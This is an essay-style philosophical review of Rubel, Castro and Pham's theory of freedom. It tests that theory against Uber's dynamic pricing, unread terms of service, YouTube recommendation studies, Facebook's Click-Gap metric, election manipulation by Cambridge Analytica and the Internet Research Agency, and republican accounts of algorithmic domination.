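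In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which the European Parliament and member states have yet to approve. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that it would stop games from selling loot boxes to under-18s and make them show the real price of virtual currencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would also give users an off switch for addictive features.

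Rubel and colleagues ask for regulation that "nudges users to be self-critical about their agency", and the off switch is close to that. It would also work as a rough authenticity test, because someone who turns a feature off has disowned the habit it encouraged. But the people with the strongest habits may be the least likely to use it. A ban that covers only minors would also do nothing for adults who spend heavily.

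### Uber's pay since 2023

Uber drivers' pay has become harder to predict since Rubel and colleagues wrote, though it is not random by design like a loot box. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used data protection law to get their records from Uber. Until 2023, Uber took a fixed share of each fare, at first 20 percent and later 25. It then introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently.

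In the following year, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £22.20 to £19.06, counting time spent waiting for jobs. Of the 114 drivers with records for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. The drivers had also joined a scheme run by a workers' rights group, so they may have been unusually dissatisfied. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025).

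Binns and colleagues measured how predictable pay was by training a model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in the next. They scored it by R-squared, where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 for 2022 but −54 for 2023, when dynamic pricing arrived. It scored 0.89 for 2024, after training on a year of dynamic pricing.

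The recovery suggests that Uber's pay does not work much like a slot machine, where past plays don't help a gambler predict the next one. Pay for a given trip followed a pattern, but drivers had to rediscover it without the researchers' pooled data and more than 60 variables. Drivers also have to guess which trips they will be offered, which the model did not try to predict. So this evidence gives more support to a complaint about what drivers can understand than to one about conditioning.

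Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and forbade them to ask. Its share still averaged 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber took more than half. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. One driver said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing and many other things "because we do not have any other option".

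### Contracts nobody reads

Agreement of this sort is the main example of a deliberative challenge. Human reasoning is error-prone and limited, and Rubel and colleagues focus on the limits. They borrow the term "pseudo-contract" from legal scholars Robin Kar and Margaret Radin for an agreement too convoluted to reflect a real meeting of minds.

There is strong evidence that people don't read such agreements. One study found that only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software online opened the contract, and most of those read only a small part. In a 2014 experiment, six people accepted terms for free Wi-Fi that required them to hand over their first-born child for eternity. A *Guardian* journalist who resolved to read the terms of every service he used read 146,000 words in a week, which is longer than many novels.

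Brainly is a site where students help each other with homework. Its terms let it force users into arbitration. It may also license their content to others and sell their personal data in a bankruptcy, even after they close their accounts. Brainly can change the terms at any time without notice, so there is little point in reading any one version. Rubel and colleagues admit that the stakes are often low, and that it is hard to show that users are harmed when their homework answers circulate. They object that Brainly holds people responsible for choices that nobody could make competently, and profits from users' lack of understanding.

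As a remedy, they endorse a test that Kar and Radin designed for courts. A judge imagines that the parties spoke the whole text of the contract to each other face to face, and asks which parts would count as cooperative communication. Suppose a Brainly employee offered a student help with algebra, talked for an hour about arbitration and bankruptcy, and added that all of this might change tomorrow without warning. The student could reasonably say that they had agreed only to the homework help.

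Kar and Radin's test would help Uber's drivers less. One driver who complained about dynamic pricing said Uber told him that he had seen the price up front and accepted it. That exchange is short and clear enough to be understood if spoken aloud, but the driver didn't know what the passenger was paying. A court can use the test to strike out words that nobody understood, but it needs some other rule to make a company disclose a number it left out.

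Rubel and colleagues overstate the deliberative challenge when they write that with complex algorithmic systems, "epistemic competence – and therefore, freedom – is impossible to achieve". Soon afterward they say that the competence of overwhelmed users is not "all-or-nothing", and that they are neither fully free nor acting on reflex. If the first statement were literally true, everyone who uses a complex platform would be unfree, and Kar and Radin's test could not help them. The statement also conflicts with the paper's definition of freedom, which requires only an adequate quality of agency.

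Rubel, Castro and Pham would do better to claim only that nobody can fully understand these systems, and that some platforms demand more understanding than people can manage. Patients can competently consent to surgery without knowing much anatomy, partly because the law and the medical profession protect them from the worst surprises. Likewise, if courts refused to enforce surprising terms, Brainly's users could be competent enough without reading any more than they do now. This fits the "ecological" part of the theory well, but Rubel, Castro and Pham would still have to say how much understanding is adequate.

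### YouTube and radicalization

The social challenge is that other people's emotions and errors can damage a person's agency. YouTube is the main example, because YouTube said its recommendations drove almost three-quarters of viewing time. It originally designed them to maximize clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 YouTube switched to maximizing watch time, and total watch time then grew by 50 percent a year until 2015. Rubel and colleagues argue that the change also favored conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold people's attention.

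Rubel, Castro and Pham rely on what journalists had reported at the time. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, wrote software to track which videos YouTube recommended. The *Guardian* used his work to examine the thousand most recommended videos around the 2016 election, and found an 85 percent chance that YouTube would recommend a pro-Trump video rather than a pro-Clinton one. Several conspiracy theorists told the newspaper that most of their traffic came from recommendations. But the 85 percent figure does not show that the videos were extreme, or that anyone who watched them changed their mind.

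Later research suggests less dramatic effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million commenters and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often moved on to "alt-right" ones, but found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube steered right-wing users toward extreme content, but the increases in extremity were small. Chen and colleagues tracked real users' browsing and found that few people watched extreme videos, and those who did usually already subscribed to the channels.

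Liu and colleagues then tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In three of these, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and chose what to watch next, for up to five videos in all. Some participants got four recommendations at a time, two on each side of the issue. For the others, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before watching and immediately afterward.

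The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos chosen was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. The largest significant effect on opinion was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, and those whose videos grew more extreme changed their views no more than the others did.

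This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalizes ordinary viewers in a single sitting. Sessions averaged 23 minutes, though, so months of viewing might have more effect, and the experiments could have missed a small group of very susceptible people. The experiments began in 2021, after YouTube had changed its algorithm. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues also avoided the subjects that worry Rubel and colleagues most, such as white nationalism.

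Even if recommendations radicalize few people, those few may still have a complaint. But if they had already subscribed to extreme channels, their lives offline may have done more than YouTube to form their preferences. Rubel and colleagues go too far when they say that for users prone to fear, autonomy is "ruled out from the start". In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, bots with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too.

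Rubel, Castro and Pham could also argue that a toxic environment is bad for people even if it doesn't change their opinions. Substantive independence depends on a person's circumstances, and stop-and-frisk reduced it even for residents the police left alone. This argument works best for children, since YouTube's recommendations led some of them to a fake cartoon in which a character attempts suicide. It is harder to apply to most adults if they watch extreme videos as rarely as Chen and colleagues found.

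Rubel and colleagues suggest that platforms may have to give up their engagement-based business model, because smaller measures, such as the skeptical banners YouTube shows on searches about the Islamic State, are not enough. This would be a drastic remedy for a problem that affects few viewers. One-sided content also doesn't always increase engagement. When recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7 minutes longer in one of the experiments, but moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 5 minutes less in another.

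The better argument for the remedy is that it could change which videos people make. Liu and colleagues kept the supply of videos fixed and varied only which ones people saw. Part of Rubel and colleagues' account of 2012 is that YouTube began to reward watch time, which conspiracy theorists were good at generating. To find out whether that is still true, researchers would have to study what creators make when a platform changes what it rewards.

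## Is the problem with platforms really manipulation or domination?

In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, the part of the book that contains chapters 5 and 6, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue that we need a theory of freedom to explain what is wrong with loot boxes and platinum tiers, even though both look like plain cases of manipulation. They also deny that the republican complaint about arbitrary power applies to the users of these platforms. They are more convincing about manipulation than about power.

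### What counts as manipulation

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that manipulators pervert the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Rubel and colleagues reply that a manipulator can also work through a person's ability to reason. An Uber driver who is one ride short of platinum status, for example, has a good reason to accept another passenger, and Uber can exploit the driver's ability to recognize that reason.

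In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) emphasize hidden influence. Rubel and colleagues group them with other philosophers who think manipulators undermine people's autonomy and self-interest through deception or concealment. Rubel and colleagues agree that this describes many cases, but say it doesn't describe Catherine Taylor's.

Rubel and colleagues describe in chapter 4 how Taylor, who lives in Arkansas, applied for a job at the Red Cross. The background-check company ChoicePoint reported that she faced a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine, and the Red Cross turned her down. The charge was against a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint had enough information to tell the two women apart, including the Arkansas woman's address and Social Security number, but its "instant" product did not use it. The company refused to fix the error, saying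 it could not alter its sources. Taylor found at least ten other companies with false reports about her. One of them, Tenant Tracker, screened her for federal housing assistance and also attributed to her charges against a Chantel Taylor in Florida.

Taylor's case is not a counterexample to the hidden-influence view, because although nobody tricked her, nobody manipulated her either. ChoicePoint was not trying to get her to do anything. More importantly for the book, her case shows that an algorithmic system can wrong a person without manipulating them, so even a perfect theory of manipulation would not explain what was wrong with her treatment.

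Joel Feinberg and Allen Wood place manipulation on a spectrum of force between compulsion and enticement. This account fits the court cases better, because a school district that fires teachers over their scores comes closer to coercing them than to deceiving them. But it leaves out manipulation by deception, where the victim may feel no pressure. Rubel and colleagues object to simply counting both deception and coercion as manipulation, because this would not explain what the two have in common. They add that nobody can entirely avoid both, so a definition this broad could not justify condemning all manipulation.

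Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that we should identify manipulation by non-moral facts and then ask whether a particular case is wrong. They hold that manipulation is generally wrong, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as they can with unfreedom. Manipulation is wrong to the extent that it causes or reflects an affront to autonomy.

Recent books mostly support this approach. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) also defines manipulation before judging it. Sunstein points out that manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health could be the right thing to do, even if manipulation is presumptively wrong. Cohen (2025) goes further, arguing that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so.

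Robert Noggle may have found the common feature that Rubel and colleagues thought a broad definition of manipulation lacked. In *Manipulation* (2025), he argues that manipulators work by introducing a mistake into the target's mind, a theory he restates in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). Deception and pressure could then both be manipulative for the same reason, since a liar gives someone a false belief and an emotional blackmailer leads them to give guilt too much weight.

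The theory also suggests that Uber manipulated the driver who was "always chasing platinum" if it got him to overestimate what platinum status was worth, but not if he judged its worth correctly, however tired he was. Taylor's case does not count as manipulation under the theory, because the mistake about her was in a company's records, not in her mind.

### Click-Gap

Rubel and colleagues give Click-Gap as an example of permissible influence. Facebook announced this metric in April 2019 for ranking posts in users' News Feeds. It compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with the traffic it gets from the internet at large. A site that does far better on Facebook than elsewhere may be gaming the ranking, so Facebook moves its posts down. The metric is meant to keep fake news from going viral, and users can't opt out of it.

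Rubel, Castro and Pham call this epistemic paternalism. They think paternalism doesn't require interference, although on the standard definition paternalists interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. For example, Molly knows that Ray gets distracted while cooking and would refuse if she offered to buy him a smoke alarm, but she buys him one anyway. Ray can leave it in the box, but Molly has still acted paternalistically. On their definition, adapted from the philosopher Shane Ryan, an epistemic paternalist acts regardless of what the other person wants, and does so just because it might make that person epistemically better off, for example better informed.

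Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that Click-Gap supports its users' autonomy. People generally want accurate beliefs, so they are unlikely to feel alienated from beliefs they formed without the influence of a site that had gamed the feed's ranking. Publishers of fake news lose some of their reach, but they can still post, and nobody's quality of agency depends on being able to spread misinformation. As evidence that such policies work, they cite a 75 percent fall in the sharing of fake news after Facebook banned it from advertisements. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about Click-Gap.

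The Click-Gap example fits awkwardly with what they say about manipulation. In section 5.4 they write that the obligation not to manipulate "simply gives way" in this case, which suggests that users have a complaint but something else outweighs it. But if manipulation is wrong only to the extent that it affronts autonomy, and Click-Gap supports autonomy, then users have no complaint. They would do better to say that Click-Gap is not wrong in any respect, which would bring them closer to Cohen than to Sunstein.

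Rubel and colleagues doubt that Click-Gap can do much about echo chambers, which discredit outside sources. Their example is r/incels, a forum for people who had trouble finding partners, which Reddit banned in 2017 for content that encouraged violence. They suggest that Reddit could have acted earlier and more gently, by adding links to opposing views or letting people appeal when moderators excluded them for being women or for disagreeing.

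### Manipulating a population

In 2022 the same three philosophers argued that someone can manipulate a population while hardly affecting anyone in it. Pham, Rubel and Castro, in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, call this emergent manipulation. They start from Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, who thinks that manipulators are careless, in that they are not properly sensitive to the reasons of the people they influence. In the group version, a manipulator M aims to manipulate a group G when:

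(a) M uses some tactic to try to get G to do something, and

(b) M disregards whether the tactic reveals any reasons G may have for doing it.

Emergent manipulation also cannot be reduced to the manipulation of individuals, does not depend on which members of the group respond, and involves powers that only groups have, such as mobilizing a movement.

Pham and colleagues describe two forms of manipulation. In stochastic manipulation, the manipulator contacts a great many people but expects, and needs, to change the behavior of only a few. The message works better if people already lean toward it. In fragmented manipulation, the manipulator spreads the message through trusted local sources, who may not know where it came from, so it looks like part of a genuine movement.

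Rubel, Castro and Pham find both manipulation and domination in Trinidad and Tobago's 2010 election. Most Indo-Caribbeans in the country support one main party and most Afro-Caribbeans support the other, and neither group has a majority. During a campaign walk, a pensioner named Percy Villafana stood with his arms crossed and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. His gesture became the emblem of a protest movement called "Do So!", which spread on Facebook. According to Pham and colleagues, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica then secretly amplified the movement, partly by paying for graffiti that seemed to come from young people.

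Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, explained the plan in a sales presentation. The firm was working for the Indo-Caribbean side and encouraged all young people not to vote. It expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay home and young Indo-Caribbeans to obey their parents and vote. Nix claimed the difference in turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds "was like 40%", and that this swung the election by about 6 percent. He has denied that the firm ever engaged in voter suppression, and said the campaign was a protest against corruption.

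Pham and colleagues note that Nix habitually exaggerated and concede that it is unclear whether such tactics work at all. They quote Kogan's remark that the firm tried to sell "magic". Ted Cruz's presidential campaign credited its data methods for its 2016 win in Iowa, then dropped psychological profiling after losing South Carolina. Pham and colleagues also cite growing evidence that psychological targeting can be effective, but that evidence has little bearing on "Do So!" because it was aimed at young people in general.

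Nix's figures also fit the theory poorly. Pham, Rubel and Castro say that the firm needed to persuade only a small number of people, and they take the 6 percent to be a share of voters, whereas Nix was describing the swing in the result. A 40 percent difference in youth turnout would hardly be marginal. If Nix was exaggerating, as seems likely, we don't know whether the campaign changed the outcome. Whether it did matters a great deal to how far the campaign damaged the election's legitimacy, but not to whether it was manipulative, because the definition concerns only what a manipulator aims to do.

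The Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-supported influence operation, worked on a larger scale around the 2016 US election. It created pages such as "Blacktivist", "Secured Borders" and "United Muslims of America", which seemed to belong to rival American movements, and used them to spread divisive content and organize real rallies. Its content reached 126 million people on Facebook. Pham and colleagues sensibly deny that all these people lost their autonomy just by seeing it. They think the agency threatened political legitimacy by weakening people's trust in each other and in institutions like the independent press.

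This seems to conflict with the book. If manipulation is wrong to the extent that it affronts autonomy, what is wrong with manipulation that leaves everyone's autonomy more or less intact? Pham and colleagues answer that groups can have autonomy too, and extend Christman's test to groups. For example, the members of an assembly might all want to build a clinic but vote it down because vague rumors about free-riders make each member doubt that the others will contribute. Everyone has acted reasonably, but the group is alienated from its own decision.

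Unlike the assembly, the young people of Trinidad and Tobago had no agenda and took no vote as a group, and their interests diverged. Pham, Rubel and Castro claim that those who abstained might be able to affirm their choice individually, but that youth voters as a group could not. Yet if Nix's account is right, the young Indo-Caribbeans voted and their side won, so they had little to feel alienated from. It is hard to say what "youth voters" would think on reflection, because they have no single point of view from which to reflect.

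The book offers a simpler way to reconcile the two works. It treats supportive political institutions and protection from misinformation as conditions of freedom, so a campaign that erodes trust can make each citizen slightly less free without overriding anyone's judgment. Pham and colleagues leave room for this, since they allow that a collective may matter only because of the interests its members share. They would have to replace their claim that emergent manipulation can leave individual autonomy unaffected with the claim that its effect on each person is small.

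### Are drivers and users under arbitrary power?

Rubel and colleagues argue that older theories of freedom fail to account for the platform cases. Uber's drivers, overwhelmed consumers and radicalized viewers all seem to be free on the negative, positive and republican conceptions. In particular, they write, these people "are not subject to arbitrary exercises of power".

But the woman whose husband lets her vote is unfree even though he never exercises his power over her. So we need to ask what Uber could do to its drivers as well as what it has done.

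*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* (Muldoon and Raekstad 2022) defines domination as subjection to uncontrolled power. One party dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices in ways the other cannot control. Making an option worse counts as interference. If a worker can choose X, Y or Z and the company attaches a penalty to Z, it has replaced Z with "Z-minus", and so has interfered even if the worker still picks that option. Domination is *algorithmic* when an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how the power operates. Muldoon and Raekstad hold that the bosses do the dominating, because they choose the system and keep it running.

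They draw on several studies of app work. One found that Uber did not tell drivers where a passenger was going, so they could not turn down inconvenient trips. Algorithms change workers' pay in real time, and workers cannot contest the changes. Drivers whose average rating fell below 4.7 feared losing their jobs, and some workers lost their accounts without warning or any right to object. Uber's switch to dynamic pricing in Britain, a year after the article appeared, is another example.

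Some republicans would disagree. Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that Pettit and the political theorist Robert Taylor think workers can have considerable control under the right conditions, such as competitive markets or a basic income. If so, how far Uber dominates a driver depends partly on what else the driver could do. The man who chased platinum on his days off could perhaps have quit easily, in which case Uber would dominate him less than someone who needs the work to pay the rent.

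Domination doesn't explain everything that is wrong with the tiers either. A bonus makes an option better, so offering one is not interference in this sense, although Uber's power to withdraw it might be. If the drivers owned Uber and voted to keep the tiers, no boss would dominate them, but some might still work themselves to exhaustion for platinum and regret it later. If Uber instead abolished the tiers but could still cut pay and close accounts as it liked, it would dominate its drivers without engineering any of their desires.

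Ecological non-domination covers both situations. Rubel and colleagues are therefore right that republican freedom is not enough, but they did not need to claim that the drivers already have it. The claim also fits badly with what they say a few pages later, where they count the prohibitive cost of suing technology companies as a source of domination for Catherine Taylor. If she is dominated because she cannot hold ChoicePoint responsible, then a driver who cannot contest the closure of their account is dominated too.

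Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the republican complaint to ordinary users. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise spoil the surprise. He is adapting his behavior to a power he doesn't control, though nobody has interfered with him. Hamilton is more worried about platforms' influence on what people think. He accepts that recent research dispels some fears about radicalization, but argues that the *potential* to influence people compromises their freedom even if nobody uses it.

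This argument works only if platforms have that potential. Liu and colleagues' experiments found weak effects on opinion, which is evidence about what YouTube could do as well as what it has done. Platforms more clearly have power over what people see, and perhaps over their moods. Sunstein recounts that in 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves.

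Users can delete their accounts, but Hamilton argues persuasively that avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even for work. He adds that people who leave social media must still live with the politicians and laws that its users help to choose. But the same is true of people who don't watch television, and Hamilton accepts that news organizations may pose a similar threat. If every influential medium dominates the public, domination can't be what is distinctively wrong with platforms.

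Click-Gap is a harder case for Rubel and colleagues. They say that it does not dominate Facebook's users, who can still post what they like and follow whomever they like. But this shows only that Facebook has interfered very little. A republican could welcome Click-Gap and still object that Facebook alone decides whether to keep it.

### What should platforms change?

If the trouble with Uber is hidden influence, Uber should tell drivers how surges and tiers work and what passengers pay. If the trouble is that Uber leads drivers into mistakes, it should also stop making bonuses look better than they are. If Rubel, Castro and Pham are right to worry about authenticity, Uber might have to drop the tiers altogether, even if drivers understand them perfectly.

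None of this would give drivers any say over their pay. Muldoon and Raekstad dismiss voluntary promises to treat workers better, because the company would keep its power over them. They favor platforms that workers own and run, such as CoopCycle in food delivery and Eva in ride-hailing. Their workers could decide together what the software should optimize for and give each other a right of appeal. Muldoon and Raekstad admit that rivals with lower wages might drive cooperatives out of business, and that managers might come to dominate the other members. Christiaens (2024) also defends cooperative platforms and agrees that they face serious challenges.

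For social media, Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. He also calls for supranational institutions, because national governments struggle to control multinational companies. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) studies the power of AI developers in areas such as healthcare, and doubts that explanations or voluntary consultation will be enough. She wants developers to "design for non-domination", which means attending to the legal and economic structures around a system as well as the system itself. Taylor's case supports Maas. Taylor found out what was wrong with her records, but one of the companies, PublicData.com, had a policy of not correcting errors, so knowing about them was of little use to her without the power to make the company act.

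Emergent manipulation needs a different remedy, because no setting on a user's own account can protect an election. A platform would have to find networks of fake accounts, remove them, and reveal who is behind them. That would give it more discretion over political speech, the kind of power Hamilton objects to when he describes X censoring content at the request of Turkey's leaders before an election. A platform that fights manipulation on its own authority may dominate its users more, unless somebody outside the company can review and overturn its decisions.
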